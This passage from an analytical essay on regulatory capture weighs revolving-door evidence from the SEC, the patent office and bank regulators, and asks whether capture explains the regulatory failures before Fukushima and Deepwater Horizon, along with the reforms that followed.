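Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that officials at every level of government, not only regulators, try to avoid blame, and that this shapes how they present their work and design organizations. He sees some benefit in it, because arguments about blame can establish who was responsible. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish what officials do before blame arises from what they do once it has begun. The precautions they take beforehand are easier to mistake for capture. For example, a regulator's engineer might leave a company's maintenance records unopened to avoid being accused of misreading them, which also benefits the company.

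Someone looking for capture can also be misled by an agency's public statements. *Organizational reputation, regulatory talk, and strategic silence* (Maor, Gilad and Bloom, 2013) analyzes how Israel's banking regulator, part of the Bank of Israel, responded to published opinions about its work from 1998 to mid-2009. The regulator tended to stay silent on issues where its reputation was strong and on issues outside its jurisdiction. It was more likely to respond about its core work where its reputation was less secure. A critic might have taken the silence as a sign that the regulator was protecting the banks, when it may have felt no need to defend itself.

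*Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication* (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015), a later study of the same regulator, found that some types of accusation made the regulator more willing to admit a problem, though it still mostly blamed others.

Both studies examine what the regulator said, and a regulator can answer every newspaper article while treating the banks leniently in private. They still show that silence before a disaster is ambiguous evidence of capture. Public warnings, such as those from UK AISI, are ambiguous too, since an agency may issue them partly to protect its reputation.

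### Where the predictions differ

The table compares an agency that protects its reputation with one that a company rewards for leniency. The last column combines Stigler's theory with the agency-theoretic models, which differ on some points.

| What to look at | Agency protecting its reputation | Agency that a company rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Too strict where a wrong approval would be noticed, too lenient where strictness would bring complaints | Consistently toward whoever can pay |
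| Media attention | Moves decisions away from whichever mistake the media are covering | Makes favors riskier, so it reduces them |
| Weak companies | Do well if the agency knows their record or patients campaign for their product | Get no favors, whatever their record |
| Large companies | Lose most of their advantage once past submissions are taken into account | Keep their advantage |
| First product for a disease | Gains most where patients are organized | Gains most where producers are organized |
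| Longer terms for officials | More reviews when costs fall | Fewer reviews when costs fall |

Errors toward both strictness and leniency are the most useful evidence for the reputation account, but a researcher has to check whom they hurt, because a captured agency in Stigler's model is strict toward newcomers who threaten established companies. Strictness toward a large company with plenty to offer the agency is therefore better evidence. Media attention helps distinguish the accounts mainly when the press complains that an agency is too strict, since complaints about leniency should make the agency stricter under both accounts. If an agency cares about its reputation, complaints about strictness should make it more lenient even toward companies with nothing to offer, as the campaign for AIDS drugs suggests.

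Carpenter's model predicts that an unknown company will wait longer for a decision, which looks just like favoritism toward its larger rivals. A better test compares two small companies, one with a long record at the agency and one without. If the agency cares about what it knows of a company, the company with the record should get faster decisions, even though neither has much to offer.

### When the company supplies the complaints

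The best reply to the reputation account is that someone chooses which complaints to make. In Leaver's model, the company chooses which of the commission's mistakes to make public, to get more lenient decisions. She presents this as one legal way for a group to carry out the kind of threat that Dal Bó and Di Tella describe, although the company in her model only reveals the truth. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, a commission that repeatedly gives in to such a company is captured, even if nobody has been paid.

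Carpenter's results are different, because no company has to do anything for the agency to trust a familiar name or hurry the first drug for a disease. But influence can increase these advantages. When he lets the agency give more weight to companies with political clout, they benefit more from arriving first. Companies can also influence the agency through patients. Carpenter notes that some patient groups have links to the drug industry, though the vast majority don't.

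A researcher who finds that an agency gave in to criticism therefore has to ask where the criticism came from. If patients campaigned on their own, the agency was responding to the public, wisely or not. If a company organized or paid for the campaign, or publicized only the agency mistakes that hurt the company, it influenced the agency through the agency's concern for its reputation.

The remedies still differ. Longer terms should help a commissioner who fears for her next job, but could make matters worse if companies gain leniency through long relationships, and Leaver warns that her results don't justify jobs for life. She also suggests publicizing good decisions through independent audits and helping consumers to expose mistakes that favor companies. In her model, the bias disappears if both kinds of mistake are exposed, because a less able regulator can no longer hide her lack of ability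 by doing nothing. Consumer advocates could do some of this work. According to Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), 33 American states have created publicly funded advocates since the early 1970s, with the right to take part in electricity price reviews and to challenge the commission's decisions in court. An advocate should be useful under either account, since it can expose leniency whether the commissioner feared the company or owed it a favor.

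## Do future industry jobs make regulators lenient?

Job moves leave public records, which threats and friendships rarely do, so they offer the most direct test of the idea that companies reward regulators for leniency. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) set out two opposite predictions about lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. A lawyer who wants a job in private practice may go easy on companies to please future employers (*rent seeking*), or she may bring aggressive cases to build and show off her expertise (the *human capital* hypothesis).

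The second possibility can also do harm. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) call it *regulatory schooling* and point out that officials might favor needlessly complex rules because employers pay more for people who understand them.

### Reasons to leave the door open

In 1995 the economists Yeon-Koo Che and David Salant each gave reasons for tolerating some movement between agencies and industry. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the engineer finds proof by luck, but Che let the regulator's effort vary. If skill at reading maintenance records makes an engineer more valuable to the gas company, the hope of a job there gives him a reason to develop that skill, and the agency benefits from it until he leaves.

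Che also showed that a legislature may do better to tolerate some outright collusion, because an engineer must find something before he can trade his silence for a favor, which gives him a reason to search. Suppose the engineer in the gas example earns a flat salary and searches the records only if he hopes for a favor. If the legislature stops all favors, he doesn't search, and society loses $2.08 million a year, as it would without an agency. If it tolerates them, he at least reports proof of bad pipes, and the loss is about $1.90 million, not counting his effort or any waste in the favors.

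Salant argues that a regulator's hope of a future industry job can encourage investment. Once a gas company has buried $100 million of new pipes, it cannot dig them up and sell them, so the agency could cut the price of gas and leave the company unable to recover its money. A company that expects this won't build. A regulator who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to allow it a fair return, so the company builds the pipes and customers benefit.

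The kind of job matters too. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, considers a regulator whose future pay will depend on the company's value. Her prospects resemble a call option because she can take the job if the company does well and decline it if the company does badly. Suppose the job would pay 0.1 percent of the company's value and she now earns $150,000. If the company will certainly be worth $200 million, she gains $50,000 by moving. If a lax rule on debt makes it equally likely to be worth $100 million or $300 million, its average value is unchanged, but she gains either nothing or $150,000, which is $75,000 on average. Charles-Cadogan illustrates the mechanism with a calibration but does not estimate how many regulators respond to it.

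### Officials who turn down pay raises

Most studies infer the incentive created by future industry jobs from the jobs that officials eventually took. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, observed that incentive while officials were still in government. American law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. Officials count as senior once their base pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who wants to stay useful to industry therefore has a reason to keep her salary just below the threshold.

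Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined almost 22 million annual payroll records from 2004 to 2021 and found unusual clusters of salaries just below the threshold at 33 agencies, including the SEC. They estimate that 49 percent of the regulators at these agencies responded to the incentive and gave up about $6,400 a year, or 7.4 percent of the average salary. Their draft from three months earlier gave 31 percent and $11,000, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The clusters are more convincing, because the SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013 and a significant cluster appeared there only afterwards.

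This shows that many officials value their prospects in industry, but they could do so without being lenient. Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that a typical agency with a cluster imposes 8.9 fewer rules than other agencies. That is weak evidence of leniency, since the agencies differ in many other ways and some rules aren't worth having.

Their evidence from the SEC is much better. When the restriction took effect there, attorneys paid above the threshold had less to gain from industry jobs, and their enforcement activity increased. Sincere agreement with the companies would not explain that change. But the attorneys keenest on industry jobs may have left or kept their pay below the threshold, which would make those above it look tougher even if nobody changed. The result is also weak evidence about junior inspectors, because only 2.2 percent of the payroll records exceeded the threshold.

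### Patents for a future employer

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, tested whether regulators are lenient in exchange for future jobs, using individual decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Most inventors apply through a law firm, and the office's letters to the firm name both the firm and the examiner. These firms like to recruit examiners and pay them much more than the government does. Within each specialist unit, the office assigns applications roughly at random, so an examiner cannot choose the easy applications from a firm she likes.

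Tabakovic and Wollmann studied just over a million patent applications decided between 2001 and 2015, 63 percent of which were granted. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The lowest estimate compares each examiner's decisions on those firms with the same examiner's other decisions and adjusts for each firm's usual success rate, so differences in examiners' overall leniency or firms' usual success can't explain it.

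Examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them, so the leniency can't be explained only by an examiner admiring a particular firm that happened to send her good work. Under the same strict controls, other firms in the ZIP code of her eventual employer had a 5.0-point advantage, and firms elsewhere in that city had a 2.3-point advantage. The hiring firm's advantage averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak ones. Examiners who later left for these firms, unlike those who stayed at the office, also granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to end up working.

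The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited the ones examiners granted to their future employers 21 to 27 percent less often, and examiners had narrowed those patents' claims less.

This is the best evidence that future jobs make officials lenient. It doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture because it doesn't show that the firms hired examiners to win patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann think an examiner may simply avoid annoying someone she will soon ask for a job. The effect on the whole patent system is hard to judge. Examiners who later joined such firms decided only 7 percent of the applications, and their future employers filed only some of those. But the study could miss leniency by examiners who hoped for a job and never got one, because they count as examiners who stayed.

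### Tough officials who also left

The study of SEC lawyers found evidence against leniency. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported on an early version, which followed 336 lawyers in civil lawsuits from 1990 to 2007. Those who later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC had been more aggressive in referring cases to the Justice Department or naming chief executives as defendants.

Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told The New York Times that the study covered only lawyers involved in litigation. His group had found former SEC employees contacting current ones long before an investigation reached that stage. The limitation is serious because the study would miss any investigation that a lawyer dropped before it became a lawsuit.

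Lucca and colleagues looked for the same pattern among bank regulators. They collected 34,064 career histories from a professional networking site and compared moves into and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, although the number entering regulation rose even more. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should have left at such times.

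Lucca and colleagues admit that this test is somewhat naive. Banks facing enforcement orders need people who understand the orders, and may hire lenient regulators as readily as strict ones. Their data show when regulators left but not how strict they were. They cite a more precise result from Agarwal and others, who found that state regulators moved to the private sector more often if they gave harsher ratings to the banks they supervised.

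*Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2024) associates revolving-door careers among senior regulators with stricter enforcement and more complex rules. Kalmenovitz also co-authored a study in which revolving-door incentives are associated with leniency.

Companies do seem to benefit from hiring former regulators. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster found that a financial company's shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent, relative to its industry, on the day it announced such a hire. That is $60 million for a bank worth $10 billion. The average rise was 0.8 percent when the former regulator was joining the board or becoming one of the top three executives. Investors may have expected the hires to bring favors, or just better advice on the rules.

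Emery and Faccio (*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, 2025) favor an explanation based on knowledge. They mapped the careers of 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 firms and found that firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing an official who had left an agency within the previous two years. But Charles-Cadogan notes that they also found that some of these contracts became more expensive when renegotiated, which is harder to see as a benefit to the public.

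*How Firms, Bureaucrats, and Ministries Benefit from the Revolving Door* (2026), which covers the first jobs of all former Japanese civil servants, finds that high-ranking officials from elite economic ministries are the most likely to join for-profit firms.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that toughness hurts some future employers and helps others. An examiner who rejects a firm's application costs the firm's client a patent. An SEC lawyer who sues a bank does no harm to the law firm she hopes to join, and creates work for firms that defend banks. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that the law firms' preference for harsh SEC lawyers isn't specific to particular defendants. (Staff moves between AI safety institutes and the few companies they test look more like the patent case, because the likely employer is the company under test.)

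It also matters who can observe the decision. A lawsuit against a chief executive is public, so other law firms can see how well the SEC's lawyer handles it. Hardly anyone except the applicant and its law firm notices a leniently granted patent. Supervisors have to approve examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp. An SEC lawyer can therefore build a reputation for skill more easily than a patent examiner can, and the examiner risks less by being lenient.

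Some of the disagreement may arise because abler lawyers are more likely to leave for industry. Suppose an agency has 50 able lawyers, who would each win ten cases a year, and 50 others, who would each win six. Half of the able lawyers and a tenth of the others will leave for industry, and the hope of a job makes each of them drop one case they would have won. Those who leave then win 8.3 cases on average, and those who stay win 7.4. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that job prospects make lawyers tougher, even though they made every lawyer who left more lenient.

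The patent data show this mixture. Patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents, so these examiners seem to have been better at the job overall, but they were lenient toward firms they might want to work for. The SEC study could have missed this kind of selective leniency, because skilled lawyers are both tougher enforcers and more likely to find jobs in industry.

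Studies that follow the same official over time largely avoid this problem. Charles-Cadogan quotes Dal Bó's review, which reports that Federal Communications Commission members who later took industry jobs increased their support for the industry by nearly 11 percent in their last year in office. He also cites Katic and Kim (2024), who found that firms that hire regulators get better treatment mainly just before the move. The prospect of a specific job therefore probably produces some leniency, even among officials who are tough for most of their careers.

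### What cooling-off rules buy and what they cost

A cooling-off rule should help most where an official decides cases that matter to her next employer. Even there, a short wait removes only part of the temptation. If a job in industry would raise her pay by $50,000 a year for ten years, a one-year wait would take away $50,000 of the $500,000 gain.

The American rule for senior officials is weaker than that, because it restricts former officials' contact with the agency, not the jobs they can take. A former SEC attorney can, the day after she leaves, join a firm that defends clients against the SEC and advise her colleagues before they meet the agency. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, POGO pointed out that he could still give such advice during his cooling-off year. Other rules last longer but cover less, such as the permanent ban on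 former officials contacting their agency about a matter on which they personally worked.

Officials can also avoid the rule by keeping their pay down. Congressional staff did the same after a 2007 law barred better-paid staff who became lobbyists from contacting their former employers for a year. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* shows that staff moved into jobs that paid just below the law's threshold. According to PoliSciData's summary of the study, those who avoided the rule were more likely than similar colleagues to become lobbyists, and they earned more revenue when they started.

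Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their payroll estimates to model the effect of different rules.

| Change to the one-year restriction | Leniency | Supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | Falls by 0.5% | Falls by 0.13% |
| Abolish it | Rises by 1.7% | Rises by 0.2% |

By these figures, for every 1 percent of recruits deterred, the existing year prevents about 8.5 percent of leniency and a second year would prevent less than 4 percent. All the effects are small, partly because officials can stay below the threshold. An unavoidable rule would presumably reduce leniency more and deter more recruits, but the model doesn't show by how much.

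Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, went much further and called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated, according to PBS. But bank regulatory agencies already have trouble keeping good people. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The most educated left soonest. A lifetime ban might keep some regulators in their posts, but others would never apply. At the patent office, it could drive away the examiners who grant better patents on average.

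A one-year rule is therefore worth keeping where officials judge likely employers, but the evidence doesn't support making it much longer. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a conditional rule, which would let an official take an industry job depending on what she had reported about the firm. Skilled officials who had not been lenient could then still move to industry. But this works only if the legislature can interpret the reports, and the legislature could not distinguish an honest engineer who found no proof from one who hid it.

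Agencies could also check the decisions themselves. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that stronger internal governance might achieve more than longer restrictions on later jobs. The patent office, for instance, could give a random sample of applications to a second examiner with the law firm's name removed. If the first examiner had been much more generous to firms that recruit examiners, the office would find out while she still worked there.

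## Were the regulators captured before Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon?

Agencies rarely check their own decisions closely, so the fullest accounts of how a regulator dealt with its industry tend to come from inquiries after a disaster. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. In both countries, official inquiries concluded that the disaster was preventable and that the regulator shared the blame.

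### Japan's regulators and the power companies

The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission of inquiry in December 2011, the first in its history. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its ten members held 900 hours of hearings and made nine trips to nuclear plants. They could demand documents, a power Congress never gave the American inquiry. They published their findings in 2012 as *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*.

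The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which inspected Japan's nuclear plants, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between inspection and promotion jobs. An official who ordered a costly shutdown would therefore have annoyed the ministry that decided his next promotion, even if no company had offered him anything.

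The most damaging documents concern a *station blackout*, the loss of alternating current throughout a plant, which led to the meltdowns. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body that wrote safety guidelines, considered whether plants should prepare for a long blackout. It told the power companies that they didn't need to, because a blackout was unlikely and other safeguards existed, and then asked them to write the report explaining why. The Diet inquiry had to use its legal powers to get the evidence, after the Commission had failed to answer several requests. In McCarty's model, an agency relies on a company because only the company knows what a rule would do. That doesn't describe this case well, since the officials had reached their conclusion before they asked the companies to justify it.

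The evidence on the tsunami is more mixed. NISA was lenient about a danger it understood in general, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, withheld its most alarming estimate for three years. From 2006, both knew that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, and gave it no specific instructions. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters, while the reactors stood about 10 meters above the sea. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-meter estimate on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

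NISA also tolerated delays in earthquake checks. TEPCO's final report on the plant was due in June 2009, but the company moved its internal deadline to January 2016. By the time of the accident, TEPCO had done none of the required reinforcement on the three reactors that melted down.

The companies resisted new rules through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. The Diet inquiry found that TEPCO opposed new safety rules because they would interfere with running its plants and weaken its position in lawsuits. Regulators had told the public for decades that the plants were safe, and they worried that ordering companies to strengthen them would cast doubt on that. A wish to avoid blame may therefore explain some of the delay.

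At a hearing in February 2012, Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, said that while other countries improved their rules, Japan had spent its time making excuses for not doing so. Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed NISA during the accident, said at the same hearing that he came from the administrative side of the civil service and lacked technical expertise.

The evidence that the hope of industry jobs influenced regulators is much weaker. Retired Japanese officials often take posts in industries they once oversaw, a custom called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". METI counted 68 former officials who had joined power companies over 50 years, or little more than one a year. One of them, Toru Ishida, had headed the ministry's energy agency, to which NISA was attached, and became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011. Officials could therefore hope for such jobs, but the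 inquiry didn't trace the delays over blackouts, tsunamis or earthquakes to that hope.

### Does the Japanese case pass?

The first of Carpenter and Moss's three requirements for showing capture, a standard for the public interest, is easy to meet here because almost everyone wants reactors to survive a foreseeable flood. The postponed measures meet the second, a shift away from that standard. The federation's lobbying largely meets the third, intent and action by the industry. But NISA might have delayed even without the lobbying, because it belonged to a ministry that wanted the reactors running.

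The inquiry used the word "capture" more loosely. It wrote that a lack of expertise had resulted in regulatory capture, so the word described the regulators' dependence on the industry more than anything the industry did. In his message to readers of the English edition, the inquiry's chairman, the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority, and thought that other Japanese people in the same jobs might well have done the same. In *The Fukushima Nuclear Disaster, The Earthquake and the Tsunami Revisited*, he later announced a book about the accident called *Regulatory Capture: When Groupthink Can Kill*. But groupthink and capture are different explanations. If everyone had believed that reactors were safe, the companies would not have needed to campaign against rules.

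National habits also can't explain why some Japanese plants were better prepared. Tokai Daini, a plant farther south, had the same regulator but a different owner. After the local government revised its tsunami forecast in 2007, the owner raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps. The tsunami still flooded part of the pump area, but enough equipment survived to cool the reactor.

One failure at NISA fits neither capture nor dependence on companies for information. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment. NISA learned about these measures, which TEPCO didn't know about, but didn't pass them on, although nobody had asked it to keep them secret. The Diet inquiry thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

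### Thin inspection and missing rules in the Gulf

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a branch of the US Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated safety on the rigs. By 2010 it was collecting about $13 billion a year. The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill said the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation in 1982, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

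That inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reported in January 2011. It found that the agency's budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were moving into much deeper water. A safety board that the Interior Department set up after the spill counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54, compared with five inspectors for 23 facilities in the Pacific region. Almost half the inspectors the board surveyed thought they had received too little training.

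The rules had gaps too. Before leaving a well, a crew can lower the pressure inside it to check whether oil and gas leak in. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon misread the results of this *negative-pressure test* hours before the explosion. Federal rules didn't require the test or explain how to interpret it.

MMS had tried to write stricter rules. In 1991 it suggested requiring companies to run formal programs for finding and controlling hazards, but settled for a voluntary industry standard. A binding rule came only in October 2010, six months after the explosion. In 2003 the White House opposed MMS's attempt to make companies report more warning signs of danger. Grossman (2011) quotes the National Commission's finding that government attempts to increase oversight were "regularly and intensely resisted".

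MMS kept proposing new rules and then giving way. This fits political pressure better than the theory that oil companies had bought the agency, since a bought agency would have left the rules alone. However, a company that can get the White House to stop a rule doesn't need to buy the agency.

The industry also influenced regulation through its technical knowledge. *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the National Commission's report, explains that MMS had relied on standards written by the American Petroleum Institute, which was also the industry's main lobbying organization. The commission thought these standards had increasingly fallen short of the industry's best practice. An honest official who copied an industry standard into a federal rule could therefore weaken the rule without knowing it.

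### Football tickets and a salvage letter

Several investigations by the Interior Department's inspector general found payments or gifts to MMS staff. *DOI* (Snow, 2010) describes an earlier one that found serious ethical lapses in the agency's royalty operations in Lakewood, Colorado. *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall, 2010) reports on safety inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Investigators interviewed 15 inspectors and supervisors and read hundreds of emails. They found that companies had paid for lunches, hunting and fishing trips, and entry to shooting contests, and that two inspectors had flown on a private plane to a college football game.

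One inspector told an oil company employee by email that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". If he was telling the truth, he would have been lenient with them without the gifts. The district manager said that almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and had grown up in the same towns as industry staff. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," he told the investigators. This is strong evidence of a shared outlook and close relationships, the channels that Kwak described in bank regulation.

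Another inspector negotiated for a job with Island Operating Company, which ran platforms for their owners, while he was still inspecting those platforms. He had reported 16 violations in 47 inspections from October 2007 to May 2008. After the negotiations began in June, he made four more inspections and reported none. If violations turned up at random at his earlier rate of about one in every three inspections, he would find none in four about a quarter of the time, so the case proves a conflict of interest but is only weak evidence of leniency.

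The clearest apparent exchange involved Donald Howard, a regional supervisor in New Orleans. Between 2004 and 2006 he accepted about $6,678 in trips, meals and other gifts from Rowan, a drilling contractor. He then improperly issued a letter ordering Rowan to salvage a rig that had sunk in a hurricane. The letter appeared important to Rowan's efforts to collect $90 million in insurance. Howard lost his job in January 2007 and later pleaded guilty to hiding gifts on a disclosure form. Kendall found that gift-taking at Lake Charles then fell drastically, so enforcement evidently curbs gifts, though it could hardly undo friendships that began in childhood.

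None of this involved the well that exploded. The Lake Charles office didn't supervise it, Howard had left three years before the explosion, and his favor affected an insurance claim, not a safety decision.

### Did Congress get what it asked for?

In *Captured by Disaster*, the political scientist Carrigan (2014) rejects capture as the main explanation for the agency's failure. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) summarizes an early version of his argument. The worst misconduct mostly took place in the revenue collection unit, which was separate from the safety offices in location and function. For most of the agency's existence, Congress had questioned it about revenue and paid little critical attention to safety.

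On this account, MMS neglected safety because politicians cared more about the other goals they had given it. Many people outside the industry were content with the results. In 2004 the US Commission on Ocean Policy concluded that both the industry's safety record and its regulation had improved significantly since the last major American blowout, off Santa Barbara in 1969. Three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, President Obama proposed opening more coastal waters to drilling. Carrigan recalls in *Reform in Real Time* that "drill, baby, drill" had become a political chant.

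Carrigan's argument about Congress is more convincing than his argument about where the misconduct took place. Lake Charles was a safety office, and Howard worked on the agency's offshore side, so the problem wasn't confined to royalty collectors in Colorado. Those collectors were separate, but that doesn't settle whether money affected safety, because the offshore side both sold leases and approved drilling.

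Carrigan also reasons that if revenue collection had been undermining safety, congressional overseers would probably have pointed it out. But their silence is weak evidence, since he shows that they weren't looking closely at safety, and a committee interested only in revenue could easily miss an agency's quiet failure.

His account also leaves open where Congress's priorities came from. If voters wanted cheap fuel and the Treasury wanted the money, democratic politics produced the bad regulation. If oil companies obtained those priorities with campaign money, Stigler's theory would explain them, and the capture would have happened in Congress. We can't tell which is true from the inspector general's files on football tickets.

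### The evidence by mechanism

| Mechanism | Fukushima | Deepwater Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Some former ministry officials had jobs at power companies, but no known decision depended on one | Inspectors took gifts, and one supervisor did a favor for a company that gave him some, but neither involved this well |
| Information | Companies drafted the official reasons for not preparing for long blackouts, and TEPCO held back its tsunami estimate | MMS built rules on standards written by the industry's main lobbying organization |
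| Outlook | Regulators and companies were both committed to the claim that reactors were safe | Inspectors had worked with company staff and had known some of them since childhood |
| Political pressure | The safety agency belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Congress concentrated on revenue, and the White House opposed a reporting rule |
| Incapacity | NISA's head lacked technical training, and the agency didn't pass on American precautions | One inspector covered about 54 facilities, and the rules omitted an important test |

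Payment, the mechanism central to Laffont and Tirole's model, has the weakest connection to either disaster. Investigators found many gifts in Louisiana but didn't connect them to the Deepwater Horizon well, although secret rewards are hard to find. The other four rows of the table each include facts directly related to the missing precautions.

Fukushima is the stronger case of capture, because an identifiable industry association campaigned for years against the kind of rules that might have helped. In the Gulf, industry resistance also delayed safety rules, but MMS would probably have been weak even without that resistance, because it was short of money and politicians were enthusiastic about drilling.

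### What the reforms have achieved

In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The authority can apply new safety rules to existing reactors. According to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of Countermeasures for the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations*, the law also requires the Cabinet to report to the Diet every year on its response to the inquiry.

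The new regulator has been willing to hurt large companies. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security lapses, and it kept the ban for more than two years. In 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because an active fault might run beneath it. If companies had bought the agency, it probably would not have made these decisions, since these operators had plenty to offer it.

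Strict rules can still produce a complacent industry. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2026) criticizes what it calls "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone treats a pass as a guarantee of safety. Under such a system, nobody has a reason to worry about a danger that the regulator forgot to include. The alternative is to set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the company work out how to achieve it. But the regulator then has the harder job of judging whether the company's solution is good enough.

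The new authority also needs people who understand reactors, and some of them come from the industry. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, complains that regulated companies and their subcontractors lend staff to the authority, including its licensing departments. The number of these staff has risen significantly since 2012, though CNIC accepts that they are not a particularly high share of the authority's 1,064 employees. The rules forbid them to handle matters concerning the company that sent them. CNIC doesn't identify any decision that they distorted, and a regulator that refused all help from industry staff might end up with more leaders in Terasaka's position.

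The American reform began within weeks of the spill. The Interior Department replaced MMS with a temporary bureau, moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010, and a year later gave leasing and safety to different bureaus. Safety+Health reports that the National Commission called the early reorganization a "significant improvement" but thought it left deeper problems unsolved. According to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, the commission's first recommendation was a safety agency completely separate from the division that handles leasing.

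The split did little to protect safety rules from elected politicians. The department issued stricter well-control rules in 2016 under President Obama, relaxed them in 2019 under President Trump, and tightened some of them again in 2023 under President Biden. This is what one would expect if Carrigan is right that MMS followed its political superiors, because the new regulator of the wells still answered to them.

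In a later book, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan argues that giving a regulator a second task can sometimes be better than assigning that task to a separate agency. For example, officials who both lease a tract and police it can use what they know about its geology when they review a drilling plan. Separate bureaus have to pass that knowledge to each other, and a warning can get lost. Separation makes most sense when the second task pulls officials away from safety, and Carrigan disputes that this happened at MMS.

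The absence of another disaster is weak evidence that either reform worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe nuclear accident happens on average once every 1,000 years of reactor operation, and that Japan runs ten reactors. Even if the reforms had changed nothing, the country would have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one for a decade.

### How hindsight affects the findings

Official inquiries examine agencies that failed, which can make harmless features look like causes. Suppose that 80 of 100 safety agencies have close friendships with their industries, and that disasters strike at random. Inquiries would find close friendships at the agencies involved in about 80 percent of disasters, even though the friendships caused none of them. To find out whether such friendships matter, investigators would have to examine agencies that had no disaster just as closely, but nobody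 appoints a commission to do that. Coglianese and Carrigan (2012), in *Oversight in Hindsight*, warn against treating a calamity as proof that the regulatory system has broken down, since even good regulation leaves some risk.

Some of the evidence is less vulnerable to this problem because it predates the disasters. The inspector general's investigation at Lake Charles began with an anonymous letter in 2008, and investigators completed their report on March 31, 2010, three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The exchange about blackouts took place almost 20 years before the Fukushima accident. These records of officials' behavior were made without hindsight, although the inquiries still decided afterward which ones mattered.

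Hindsight affects judgments about prevention even more. In 2008, TEPCO's 15.7-meter estimate rested on a disputed theory of where a large earthquake could occur, though it looks decisive now. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a sea wall based on the estimate would probably not have kept the water out, because the actual earthquake and tsunami were much larger than the ones it assumed. One judge dissented, arguing that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the accident. If the majority is right, then even if NISA was captured, its capture may not have caused the meltdowns.

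Those who appoint an inquiry may also influence what it finds. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of four investigations into the accident, reports that each sponsor distrusted the others and expected biased results, which affected how it chose members. A legislature has an obvious reason to prefer finding that its agency misled it to finding that the agency did what legislators wanted. Carrigan's argument supports the second conclusion, which is uncomfortable for Congress, and it came from an academic, not a congressional committee.

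## Should agencies have less discretion?

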